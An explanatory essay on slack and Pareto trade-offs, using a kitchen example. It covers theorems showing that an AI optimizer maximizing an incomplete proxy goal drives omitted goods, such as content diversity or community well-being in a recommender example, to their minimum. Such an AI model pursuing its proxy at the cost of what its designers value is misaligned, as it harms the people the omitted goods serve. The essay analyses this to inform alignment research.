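# Slack below the Pareto frontier: when optimizing for some goods must cost others

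## What slack is, and when a trade-off binds

A system is Pareto efficient when it wastes nothing, so that getting more of one valued thing always means getting less of another. The idea is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who introduced it in 1909. Economists usually apply it to people, and O'Reilly's *The Efficiency Standard* defines a situation as efficient when no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. It applies equally well to the several things that one person, firm or society wants at once, such as output, safety and clean air. A reformer who finds waste in a system can get more of all of them by removing it, but once the waste is gone, she has to give up some of one to get more of another.

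An argument about advanced AI depends on this difference. Engineers cannot write down everything people value, so they give a system a simpler goal, and the worry is that a strong optimizer will sacrifice whatever that goal leaves out. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates the intuition with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that such a system will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. If no waste is left, a higher score has to come at the expense of something else, but if there is plenty, the optimizer can raise its score for a while without taking anything from anyone. How much the argument should worry us therefore depends on how wasteful real systems are and whether stronger optimization uses up the waste.

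### Goods, limits and waste in one kitchen

A good is any feature of an outcome that someone values and that can vary in amount. The feasible set is every combination of goods that can be achieved with the available resources and knowledge. In *Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, a worker earns €30 an hour and can work up to 16 hours a day. She can have 24 hours of free time and nothing to spend, 16 hours and €240, or 8 hours and €480. She could also end up with 16 hours and only €200 if she lost €40 on the way home.

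A Pareto improvement is a change that increases at least one good without reducing any other. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible combinations that allow no such change. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes two farmers who each choose between a pesticide and a gentler method of pest control. If both choose the pesticide, each gets a payoff of 2, and if both choose the gentler method, each gets 3. If only one chooses the pesticide, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1. Going from 2 each to 3 each is a Pareto improvement. The outcomes with payoffs of 4 and 1 are also on the frontier, because any move away from them lowers the payoff of the farmer who gets 4. An outcome on the frontier can therefore still provide very little of one good.

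Slack is the distance between a system's position and the frontier. Suppose a restaurant kitchen has 10 staff hours a day. Staff spend 4 on meals and 3 on cleaning, and waste 3 waiting for deliveries and looking for pans. The owner cares about meals and cleanliness but judges the manager on meals alone. Meals are a proxy, the measured objective that stands in for everything the owner values, and cleaning is an omitted good. The manager can raise meals from 4 hours to 7 by using the wasted time, while cleaning stays at 3. An eighth hour of meals has to come out of cleaning, so the trade-off binds once meals reach 7 hours.

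A manager who keeps going ends with 10 hours of meals and no cleaning, unless something sets a higher floor, the lowest level to which an omitted good can go. An inspector who closes any kitchen with less than an hour of cleaning would put the floor at 1, and the manager would stop at 9. (The AI researchers Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020, for a general model of this sort, that complete maximization of the proxy leaves every omitted good at its floor.)

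The 3 idle hours are slack only if nobody gets anything from them. If the cooks rest in that time, or if it lets the kitchen cope with an unexpected coach party, then some of those hours, perhaps all, are not slack for an owner who values rest or readiness. How much slack a system has depends on which goods we count.

### What an hour is worth

The lecture notes *Duality* define the shadow price of a resource as the most that someone would pay for one more unit of it. In the original kitchen, three of the ten staff hours are idle, so the manager would pay nothing for an eleventh, and an hour of cleaning would not reduce the time spent on meals. When 7 hours go to meals and 3 to cleaning, the shadow price of a staff hour rises above zero because an extra hour would allow another hour of meals. Each hour added to cleaning would now take an hour from meals.

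Linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan when the objective and all the limits are simple weighted sums, makes this exact. Write *m* for hours of meals and *c* for hours of cleaning, and suppose the owner insists on at least 3 hours of cleaning. The manager's problem is then:

maximize *m*, subject to *m* + *c* ≤ 10 and *c* ≥ 3.

The best plan has *m* = 7. An eleventh staff hour would raise it to 8, so the shadow price of staff time is 1, in hours of meals. If the kitchen's oven can handle only 5 hours of cooking, the best plan drops to *m* = 5 and, with cleaning at 3, leaves 2 staff hours unused. More staff time would no longer raise *m*, so its shadow price is 0, while the shadow price of oven capacity is 1. The shadow price of the cleaning requirement also falls to 0, because dropping the requirement would not free any oven capacity.

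In both versions, the unused amount of a resource multiplied by its shadow price is zero, a condition called complementary slackness. In the general form, given in Carleton University's notes, either *yᵢ* = 0 or *aᵢ* · *x* = *bᵢ* for each limit *i*, where *x* is the best plan, *aᵢ* · *x* is how much of the resource that plan uses, *bᵢ* is how much there is, and *yᵢ* is its shadow price. So a resource that the best plan does not use up has a price of zero. The lecture notes *Optimality conditions in linear programming* work through the opposite case, a plan of 24 chairs and 14 tables that uses all the available labor and mahogany. Both prices are positive, 4 for labor and 1 for mahogany.

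Such prices come from a second optimization problem. Brown University's *APMA 1210 Lecture 9* (2022) illustrates it with a farmer who grows wheat and barley with limited land, fertilizer and pesticide, and a planning board that sets prices for those inputs. The board minimizes the total it would pay for the farmer's inputs, but for each crop it must pay at least as much for the inputs to one unit as that unit would earn. The lowest total equals the farmer's highest profit. By complementary slackness, if the farmer's best plan leaves some pesticide unused, the board's price for pesticide is zero.

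The theorem concerns the best plan, so it doesn't carry over directly to badly run systems, which aren't following one. With the small oven, hours stand idle because something else is scarce, and no manager could turn them into meals. In the original, badly run kitchen, hours stand idle because the work is poorly organized. The linear program would price an hour there at 1, but the actual manager gains nothing from an extra hour until someone sorts out the deliveries. Organizing the work better may be expensive.

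### Three sources of gain

Using the idle hours can raise the kitchen's total value without reducing any good. A kitchen already on the frontier can still gain by changing its mix. If the owner values a fourth hour of cleaning more than a seventh hour of meals, then moving from 7 hours of meals and 3 of cleaning to 6 and 4 raises total value, even though it produces fewer meals. The remaining way to raise total value is a frontier shift, in which new technology or knowledge enlarges the feasible set. A machine that halves the labor of cleaning would let the staff do 3 hours' worth of cleaning in 1.5 hours and spend the other 8.5 on meals.

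From outside, a frontier shift is easy to mistake for the removal of slack, because several goods can rise together in both cases. But slack eventually runs out, while the frontier can keep moving. A shift also creates slack. A kitchen that buys the machine but keeps its old rota is 1.5 hours further from its frontier than before. Whether trade-offs come to bind therefore depends partly on how fast the system moves compared with the frontier. A comment under the online essay *Moloch and the Pareto Optimal Frontier* predicts that a system moving much faster than the frontier will reach it and then move along it. If the frontier moves faster, the trade-off may take a long time to bind, or may never bind.

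### Farrell's score

The usual measure of slack comes from Michael Farrell, a Cambridge economist who in 1957 worked out how to compare businesses that use several inputs. Simple ratios such as output per worker mislead here. *The Frontier Production Function* (King, 1980) points out that a firm can look excellent on that ratio only because it uses a great deal of capital. Farrell instead defined a firm's technical efficiency as the common factor by which it could shrink all its inputs and still produce the same output. Economists call this measure radial because, on a graph of the inputs, shrinking them all by the same factor moves the firm along a straight line towards the origin.

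The kitchen does 7 hours of useful work with 10 hours of staff time, so it scores 0.7. We can also calculate the score by holding staff time fixed and increasing both goods in proportion. They could grow by a factor of 10/7, to about 5.7 hours of meals and 4.3 of cleaning, and the inverse of that factor is again 0.7. *Productivity Interpretations of the Farrell Efficiency Measures and the Malmquist Index* (Førsund, 2015) explains that the two methods give the same score whenever doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. Otherwise, the scores can differ.

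Farrell distinguished wasting inputs from using them in the wrong proportions, and Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, put this distinction at the centre of his contribution. Suppose the kitchen uses 50 units of gas along with its 10 staff hours, and could do the same work with 7 hours and 35 units. Its technical efficiency is still 0.7. At €20 an hour for staff and €1 a unit for gas, the kitchen now spends €250 and would spend €175 without the waste. If the cheapest way of doing the work takes 5 hours and 40 units, for €140, then the kitchen would still have the wrong mix of inputs after cutting the waste, and its price efficiency is 140/175, or 0.8. The product of the two scores is 0.56, which is the ratio of the lowest possible bill to the current one.

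In the same picture, King treats technical change as a drift of the whole frontier towards the origin. He warns that economists cannot tell such progress from the closure of the worst firms by looking at an average over firms. With scores for two dates, they can split a firm's change in productivity into a change in its efficiency and a shift of the frontier, though Førsund cautions against treating this split as a causal explanation.

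In practice, nobody observes the frontier. Farrell estimated it from the best firms in the sample, so a score of 1 means only that no firm in the data does better. If the best kitchen in town wastes an hour a day, every kitchen in town has more slack than its score suggests. Hussain (2004) writes in *Methodological Issues in Production Efficiency Measurements* that the radial score also fails most of the conditions Färe and Lovell set in 1978 for an efficiency index. For example, a kitchen that needs as few staff hours as any rival but burns twice the gas can score a perfect 1, because it cannot cut both inputs by the same proportion. Even with these faults in the score, studies of whole industries find many producers well below the best.

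### Weak and strong optimization

How soon a system uses up its slack depends on optimization pressure, that is, on how hard some process searches for high proxy scores. A weak optimizer tries a few rotas and keeps the one with the most meals. A strong one goes through every rota there is. The essay *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* takes up a 2008 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to think of optimization power as the ability to pick out states that rank high in some order of preference. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) represents rising pressure as selection of an ever smaller top fraction by proxy score, the best tenth, say, and then the best thousandth. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead have an agent maximize

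λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a baseline policy),

and call λ the optimization pressure. With λ near zero the agent stays close to the baseline, and with a large λ it goes wherever the proxy is highest.

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement of what optimization does to a proxy, is popularly put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, made the original claim that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies at least four mechanisms. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors; extreme scores may occur only in conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds; acting on the measure may cut its causal link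 to the goal; and other people may game it. The kitchen is an example of the second mechanism. Up to 7 hours, a kitchen can produce more meals without cleaning less, so an owner with records from slack kitchens would think the meal count an excellent guide to how well they were run, but it stops being a good guide past 7 hours.

A proxy can still be useful under Goodhart's law. In the distributions that *Take Goodhart Seriously* reviews, selecting on the proxy keeps improving the true goal if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection first becomes pointless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises, because large errors coincide with low values of the goal. Marklund and colleagues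 prove what they call Goldilocks' law, that under a mild condition some proxy, optimized with some limited amount of pressure, beats the baseline, however little the designer conveys about what she values. With unlimited pressure, optimization by a sufficiently capable agent ends in catastrophe in their model. This second result depends on the strong assumption that the agent can infer nothing about one outcome's value from another's. They relax it only for clusters of outcomes that all have the same value.

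An omitted good may fall even while there is still slack. With 3 idle hours in the kitchen, the manager can get to 7 hours of meals while keeping all 3 hours of cleaning. But sending the cleaners to the stove and leaving the idle hours idle scores just as well on the owner's measure. If reorganizing the deliveries takes a month of argument and cancelling the cleaning takes one phone call, the cleaning will probably go first. There is also no reason to expect cleaning to rise, since an idle hour spent on it adds nothing to the manager's score. Neth notes that the formal model doesn't restrict the route an optimizer takes to the maximum, so true value can start falling at the first step. Slack guarantees that a harmless route to a higher score exists, but whether an optimizer takes it depends on which route is easiest.

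## The theorem that an incomplete goal drives omitted goods to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled a designer who values several goods but can tell a powerful AI system about only some of them. They proved that if the system settles at the highest attainable proxy score, by whatever route, every good missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. The proof assumes almost nothing about the system, but it relies on a strong assumption about how goods compete for resources. It does not show whether people end up better or worse off than they began.

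### The model and the proof

A state of the world is a list of amounts, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), one for each of *L* goods. True utility *U*(*s*) is a number measuring how good the state is, and it rises whenever one good rises and the others stay the same. The constraint function *R*(*s*) is the amount by which a state exceeds the available resources, and it rises strictly with every good. A state is feasible when *R*(*s*) ≤ 0 and every good is at or above its floor. In the kitchen with 10 staff hours, *R* is *m* + *c* − 10, where *m* is the hours spent on meals and *c* the hours spent on cleaning.

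The proxy depends on fewer than *L* of the goods and rises strictly with each good it includes. All three functions are continuous, meaning they have no jumps. The designer knows only that the system starts somewhere in the feasible set and moves through it until the proxy score approaches its highest feasible value.

Now suppose the system settles at a state *s*\* in which some omitted good *k* is still above its floor.

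1. Lower good *k* by a small amount, small enough to stay above the floor. The proxy score does not change, because the proxy ignores *k*.
2. Since *R* rises strictly with every good, lowering *k* has brought *R* below zero. Some resources are now free.
3. Since *R* has no jumps, the system can raise some good *j* that the proxy includes by a small amount and still keep *R* at or below zero.
4. The proxy rises strictly with *j*, so the new state is feasible and has a higher score than *s*\*.

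But *s*\* was supposed to have the highest score, so no omitted good can be above its floor at *s*\*. The same reasoning shows that *R*(*s*\*) = 0, because if any resources were left over, the system could raise *j* without lowering anything. Complete optimization therefore uses up all the slack, however much there was at the start.

None of these four steps refers to true utility, and Neth uses this to extend the theorem to a person who values only one thing but measures another because the two were correlated in the past. The thing she values is then an omitted good, and maximizing the measure drives it to its minimum. The theorem alone doesn't show that this is bad, because if the omitted goods matter little, the best state overall might also have them at their minimum.

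### A recommender system with four goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*), and true utility is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents by requiring that

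*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100.

Because of the squares, each additional unit of a good uses more of the budget than the last. Revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers choose *A* + *B* as the proxy.

If every floor is 0, the best state has 5 of each good, for a utility of 20. The proxy score is highest when *A* and *B* are about 7.07 each and the other two goods are at 0, for a utility of 14.1. Optimization ends at this state from any starting point, so whether it helps or harms depends on the utility the designers started with.

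Suppose they had 3 of each good. Utility is 12, and the system uses 36 of its 100 units of budget. It can raise *A* and *B* to 6.40 each without changing diversity or well-being, which takes utility to 18.8. Raising both any further requires reducing diversity or well-being.

| Stage | *A* and *B*, each | *C* and *D*, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
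| Slack used up | 6.40 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| | 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| | 7.00 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The last step lowers diversity and well-being by one unit each to add 0.14 to the proxy score. Even so, the designers' utility ends 2.1 higher than it began. If they had started with 4.9 of each good, using 96 units of the budget, utility would have been 19.6. Using up the slack would have raised it only to 20.0, and it would have ended 5.5 lower than it began.

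Maximizing the proxy leaves utility unchanged if the designers start with about 3.54 of each of the four goods, which uses exactly half the budget. The share is half because the proxy includes half the goods. With *J* of *L* goods in the proxy, maximizing it gives a utility of 10√*J*, while starting with *x* of each good gives *Lx*. These are equal when *x* = 10√*J*/*L*, which uses a share *J*/*L* of the budget. So maximizing a proxy with one of the four goods makes the designers better off if they were using less than a quarter of the budget, and a proxy with three does so if they were using less than three quarters. The exact rule depends on the squares and the equal weights, but it gives a rough idea of how much of the budget must be unused before maximizing a crude proxy helps.

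Utility can also rise at first in a system with no slack. Suppose the designers start with 1 each of *A* and *B* and 7 each of *C* and *D*, which uses the whole budget and gives a utility of 16. Moving towards *A* and *B* raises utility to 20, when all four goods stand at 5, and then lowers it to 14.1. The early gain comes from making the mix more even. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, which begins from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, utility rises, levels off and falls quickly. An early rise in utility is therefore poor evidence of slack unless the omitted goods held steady during it.

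### How bad it can get

In the recommender example, the floors at zero seem to be what limits the damage, but lower floors would change nothing, because a diversity of −3 would use as much of the budget as a diversity of 3. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as a case of their second theorem, which concerns very low floors, but below zero it breaks their assumption that resource use rises with every good.) Neth has an example that keeps to the assumption everywhere. People value happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and a state is affordable when

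2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a utility of 6.64. If beauty cannot fall below 0, maximizing happiness gives 4.25 of happiness and 0 of beauty. Lowering the floor to −10 would reduce beauty by 10 and raise happiness by only 0.07, to 4.32, and utility would drop to −5.7.

The second theorem generalizes this. For every level of utility, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the set of states that are within the resource limits, ignoring the floors, and have at least that utility be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving forever in one direction must eventually exceed the available resources or bring utility below the given level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for any utility level, incomplete proxy and omitted good, a low enough floor under that good guarantees that fully optimizing the proxy leaves utility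 at or below that level.

One half of the proof resembles that of the first theorem. If the set is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy score of any state worth at least the chosen amount. If the floor is low enough, the system can lower the omitted good slightly from that state and raise a good in the proxy, which increases the score. The states with the highest scores must therefore be worth less than the chosen amount.

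Compactness is plausible when people care less and less about further units of a good, or when further units take more and more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two in a good's sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a little more of the good divided by the resources it takes. If each good's sensitivity falls towards zero as the good increases, and some technical conditions hold, then the set is compact and a proxy optimizer can do unlimited harm when the omitted goods have no minimum.

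### Whether people end up worse off than they started

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, in part because it is too weak. If his example starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, utility is 4 and compactness holds. Yet maximizing happiness raises utility slightly, to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below 0. The second theorem concerns what would happen if the goods' minimum values were low, and in a given case they may not be.

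Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If the threshold for "good enough" is below that limit, every feasible state meets it, and feasible states extend downward forever, so the set of good-enough states is unbounded. Neth passes *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states exactly as before, and maximizing happiness leads to the same lopsided outcome, but compactness fails.

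He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one omitted good is above its floor. By the first theorem, maximizing the proxy then falls short of the best feasible state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, requires that some omitted good is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than today's. Complete optimization therefore makes people worse off than they are now.

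Both conditions allow a worst possible outcome. Neither requires a precise scale of utility, since Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance only on a ranking. Neth defends the stronger condition by suggesting that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are.

A well-rounded status quo still fails Actual Balance if it leaves too much of the budget idle, as the recommender with 3 of each good does. The best state with no diversity has 5.77 of each other good and a utility of 17.3. Actual Balance requires the status quo to have a higher utility than that, so an equal start needs more than 4.33 of each good, which takes over three quarters of the budget. With between 3.54 and 4.33 of each good, the condition fails but the designers still end up worse off, because the optimizer removes well-being along with diversity.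 Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary.

Neth's two measures of loss make the role of the starting point clearer. The ideal loss is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility at the proxy's maximum, and the actual loss is the utility of the status quo minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. It follows that

actual loss = ideal loss − (best feasible utility − utility today).

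In the recommender, the ideal loss is 5.9. Starting with 3 of each good leaves 8 units of possible improvement, so the actual loss is −2.1, which is a gain. Starting with 4.9 of each leaves only 0.4 units, so the actual loss is 5.5. The term in brackets includes gains from a better mix as well as slack, so predicting whether a proxy optimizer will do harm requires knowing both how wasteful the present system is and how lopsided its mix of goods is.

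### Does the model rule out gains for everyone?

One objection to the model is that it assumes away positive-sum changes. If more of any good always used up resources, the objection goes, nobody could replace a bad design with a better one or make a deal that helps both sides, yet people do both all the time.

The objection, as stated, is mistaken. In any state with *R* below zero, all the goods can rise together. The recommender can go from 3 of everything to 5 of everything, and the model does not assume that the world starts on the frontier. Even if producing more of a good uses resources, it can increase without reducing the others as long as some resources are unused, like the idle hours in the kitchen.

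A narrower version of the objection succeeds. Because *R* rises strictly with every good, lowering one good always leaves the state feasible and frees resources for the rest. This rules out cases in which producing one good reduces the resources another needs. Suppose a kitchen with no cleaning loses 3 of its 10 hours a day to blocked drains and spoiled food, and each of the first 2 hours of cleaning saves 1.5 of those hours. The kitchen has 7 hours for meals with no cleaning and 8 with 2 hours of cleaning. A manager who cares only about meals would therefore stop cutting at 2 hours of cleaning, well above the floor. If the owner valued a third hour of cleaning, the manager would still cut it, but would keep the first two because they leave more time for meals.

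In the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, one reviewer complained that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader could miss this. The reviewer restated the first theorem roughly as follows: if moving in one direction always makes more utility available in others, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. Stated this way, the theorem is hardly surprising, and the interesting question is which real goods meet this condition. If an omitted good supports the proxy, the optimizer will keep as much of it as the proxy needs. Most goods probably support a given proxy up to some point and compete with it beyond that, so the theorem will often predict the direction of change correctly but overstate how far the change goes.

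### Goods that are hard to pull apart

The model also lets the system set each good separately, limited only by its resources. Real agents choose among actions, and one action usually changes many goods at once. Across the states people can easily reach, many of the things they value rise and fall together, so it is hard to increase one without increasing others. The more goods a proxy includes, the harder it should be to find an action that raises all of them and lowers the rest.

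For example, suppose a restaurant manager can spend a fixed sum on either training the staff, which adds 2 hours' worth of meals and 1 hour's worth of cleaning a day, or installing another sink, which adds 1 of meals and 2 of cleaning. Both options increase both goods, so a manager who cares only about meals does no harm. Then the manager finds that an existing sink can be sold for the price of the training. Selling the sink and training the staff adds 1 hour's worth of meals and removes 1 of cleaning. The manager's goal hasn't changed, but with this new option, increasing meals no longer always increases cleaning.

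If capability is largely the ability to find such options, then at each level of capability a proxy can be wrong by some margin and still lead to good outcomes, and that margin shrinks as capability grows. But more capable systems may also be better at learning what people value, which would improve the proxies. Whether the proxies would improve faster than the margin shrinks is an empirical question that we can't answer from the model.

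The argument explains, without appealing to slack, why incomplete goals often cause little trouble today. A system on the frontier of what it knows how to do may still be unable to trade the omitted goods away. The argument is a weaker reason for confidence about the future, because the protection comes from the optimizer's lack of options. Another NeurIPS reviewer rejected the paper's setup for a related reason, which was that it assumes a system that can perform arbitrary tasks, and no AI system could in 2020. That objection is to applying the theorem to the systems of the time, and it loses force as systems become more general.

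### A proxy that includes every good

Listing everything that people value isn't enough either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every good and differ from true utility only in how they weigh one good against another. They proved that for any bounded feasible set, some tradeoff proxy leads a sufficiently strong optimizer to the worst point on the frontier.

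To prove it, Cross and colleagues take any point on the frontier and consider all the states with at least as much of every good. Of these, only the point itself is feasible, or it would not be on the frontier. A surface can therefore pass through the point, bend closely around these states and touch the feasible set nowhere else. They then score every state by its distance from the surface, measured along the diagonal on which all goods change by the same amount. This proxy rises with every good, and its only maximum among feasible states is the chosen point. In one of their examples, an AI system runs a restaurant, and some proxy that rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction leads it to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

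In the recommender example, the worst point on the frontier has 10 of one good and none of the others, for a utility of 10, compared with 14.1 when the proxy leaves out two goods. If the proxy is a weighted sum in which revenue counts ten times as much as each of the other goods, its maximum has 9.85 of revenue and 0.99 of each of the rest, for a utility of 12.8. This is also below 14.1, so a proxy that includes every good but weights them poorly can do worse than one that omits half of them.

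The same theorem limits the damage, because the maximum of a tradeoff proxy always lies on the frontier. Otherwise, some feasible state would have more of one good and no less of any other, and would score higher. Designers who start with less than 2.5 of each good, using under a quarter of the budget, therefore finish better off under any tradeoff proxy. Such a proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state is on the frontier, which requires an unusually shaped feasible set. If every good can be at its floor at once, and it is also possible to have more of everything, the worst state is off the frontier and an optimizer with a tradeoff proxy won't settle there.

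Cross and colleagues prove only that bad proxies exist. How often training would produce a bad one depends on which proxies training favors, and they have no theory of that. They consider the idea that training favors simple proxies, but point out that the choice of how to define simplicity could make a given proxy arbitrarily likely or unlikely.

### Losses before the frontier

The table shows the least harmful path, in which diversity and well-being stay unchanged until the slack runs out. The first theorem doesn't require that path. Starting from 3 of each good, a recommender could raise *A* and *B* to 4 each and either leave the other two at 3, for a utility of 14, or drop them to 0, for a utility of 8. Both states have a proxy score of 8. The second uses only 32 units of the budget, compared with 36 at the start, so there is more slack than before even though people are worse off.

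Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge the problem when they ask how long a designer should let such a system run. In the worst case, the system makes a tiny gain on the proxy while doing enormous damage to an omitted good, and the best way to guard against that is to switch it off at once. They call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising" and then assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it does not destroy resources. An efficient system never moves a good further from its starting level than a given proxy score requires. When there is slack, it leaves the omitted goods where they are.

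With that assumption they can prove that if the designer builds the proxy from the goods with the highest sensitivity in the current state, small efficient increases in the proxy also increase true utility. In the recommender example, the most sensitive goods are always the scarcest. A designer who keeps switching the proxy as the scarcest goods change can keep increasing true utility until the sensitivities even out. In another version, the system trades some of the least sensitive good for more of the most sensitive one and holds all other goods constant. Repeating this leads to the best feasible state.

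A third reviewer for NeurIPS pointed out that the designer would need to know the true utility function to find the sensitivities, and could then give that function to the system. Holding everything else constant can also be harmful. The reviewer noted that if the height of a growing tree is not in the proxy, the system would have to keep cutting the tree back. Neth prefers the less demanding rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. On the path in the table, this rule would stop the recommender at a utility of 18.8. It would stop a system that cuts diversity first almost immediately, with almost no gain.

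Whether real optimizers are efficient in this sense depends on how much effort it takes to find and make a change, which the model leaves out. In the kitchen, cancelling the cleaning took less effort than reorganizing the deliveries, which would have been harmless. But people sometimes defend omitted goods, such as customers who leave or staff who refuse, and they can make the harmful change take more effort than the harmless one.

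If an optimizer reaches the maximum, the order doesn't affect the final state. Most real optimizers stop well short of the maximum, and for them the relative difficulty of the two routes may matter more than the amount of slack.

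## Why badly run systems do badly on many goods at once

Real systems that do well on one good often do well on others, even when the goods compete for the same resources. Well-managed factories tend to be more productive and use less energy, and well-managed hospitals tend to have fewer deaths and shorter waiting lists. This pattern does not show that pushing for one good will improve the others, because it can appear even when every system faces a strict trade-off, as long as some systems have much more to work with than others. For example, a household that spends more on its car has less left for its house, but people with expensive cars still tend to live in expensive houses because they tend to have more money.

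### Resources and shares

Biologists found this puzzle in animals. Reproduction and survival should compete for an animal's energy, but *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* notes that comparisons between individuals often show little sign of a trade-off. In 1986, van Noordwijk and de Jong proposed a model that explains why. Each system, which could be an animal, a household or a kitchen, has total resources *A*. It gives a share *B* to one good and the rest to another, so it gets *X* = *AB* of the first and *Y* = *A*(1 − *B*) of the second. When *A* is fixed, each extra unit of *X* means one less unit of *Y*.

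Suppose that *A* and *B* are independent, so that how much a unit has doesn't help predict how it divides that amount. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is positive if the two goods tend to be high in the same units and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. It equals the mean of *XY* minus the product of the means of *X* and *Y*. Let *μ* be the mean of *A* and *m* the mean of *B*.

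1. Since *XY* = *A*²*B*(1 − *B*), independence makes its mean equal to the mean of *A*² times the mean of *B*(1 − *B*).
2. The mean of *A*² is Var(*A*) + *μ*², and the mean of *B*(1 − *B*) is *m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*B*).
3. The means of *X* and *Y* are *μm* and *μ*(1 − *m*), and their product is *μ*²*m*(1 − *m*).
4. Subtracting this product from the mean of *XY* gives

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Var(*A*) × (*m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*B*)) − *μ*² × Var(*B*).

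Differences in resources therefore push the covariance up, and differences in shares pull it down.

In a hypothetical town, kitchens average 10 useful staff hours a day, after waste. On average, they spend half of those hours on meals and half on cleaning, and the share spent on meals has a standard deviation of 0.1. If useful hours have a standard deviation of 3, the covariance between meal hours and cleaning hours is 9 × 0.24 − 100 × 0.01 = 1.16, and the correlation is 0.35. In a second town, where useful hours have a standard deviation of only 1 and everything else is the same, the covariance is 0.24 − 1 = −0.76, and the correlation is −0.60. In every kitchen in both towns, an hour spent on meals is an hour not spent on cleaning. The correlation changes from negative to positive when the standard deviation of useful hours rises above about 2.

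A kitchen can have few useful hours because it employs few people or because it wastes their time. Only the waste is slack, but both have the same effect on the correlation between goods. To see the trade-off, researchers have to compare units with similar resources. In figs, for example, seeds compete for resources with the wasps that pollinate the tree, but *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* reports that the expected trade-off appears only after researchers control for each fig's resources.

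*How much energetic trade-offs limit selection?* calls the assumption of independence too restrictive for the variety of strategies found in nature. Suppose three kitchens have 8, 10 and 12 useful hours and spend 4, 7 and 10 of them on meals. That leaves 4, 3 and 2 hours for cleaning, so the less time a kitchen wastes, the dirtier it is. This could happen if the managers who are best at removing waste also push hardest on the owner's measure.

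### Comparing only the best

Since *X* and *Y* add up to *A*, the covariance also has a simpler form, which *Relative flux trade-offs and optimization of metabolic network functionalities* gives for this model:

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = ½ × (Var(*A*) − Var(*X*) − Var(*Y*)).

If all the units in a group have nearly the same total, Var(*A*) is close to zero and the covariance must be negative. A researcher who studies only top performers selects such a group. The table shows what happens in the first town if useful hours follow a bell curve and the researcher selects kitchens by their total.

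| Kitchens compared | Mean useful hours | Standard deviation | Correlation of meals and cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0 | 3.0 | +0.35 |
| Bottom half | 7.6 | 1.8 | +0.14 |
| Top half | 12.4 | 1.8 | −0.31 |
| Top tenth | 15.3 | 1.2 | −0.72 |

The top and bottom halves vary equally in their totals, but the two goods are negatively correlated only in the top half. This is because the same difference in shares moves more hours from one good to the other when there are more hours to divide. So a consultant who works with struggling kitchens could sincerely report that good things go together, while a judge comparing the town's best restaurants could report that they conflict.

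A negative correlation among the best kitchens does not show that they have reached the frontier. If every kitchen in the top tenth wasted two hours a day, the correlation would be just as negative, because it depends on how similar their totals are, not on how high those totals could be.

### Energy use in British factories

*Modern Management* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2010) tested whether well-run firms also use less energy. Interviewers telephoned managers of British manufacturing plants and gave scores from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how the firm reviewed its results and what it did about poor ones. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' finances. The researchers then matched the scores to census data on 272 firms for 1999 to 2004.

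Better management, measured from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was associated with 17.4% less energy spending relative to output and 3.7% higher total-factor productivity, which is output after allowing for all inputs. The energy result held when the researchers compared energy spending with costs instead, which addresses the possibility that well-managed firms charge higher prices and so have more revenue relative to their energy use. A smaller sample with data on fuel quantities also linked better management to lower carbon dioxide emissions, but the evidence was weaker.

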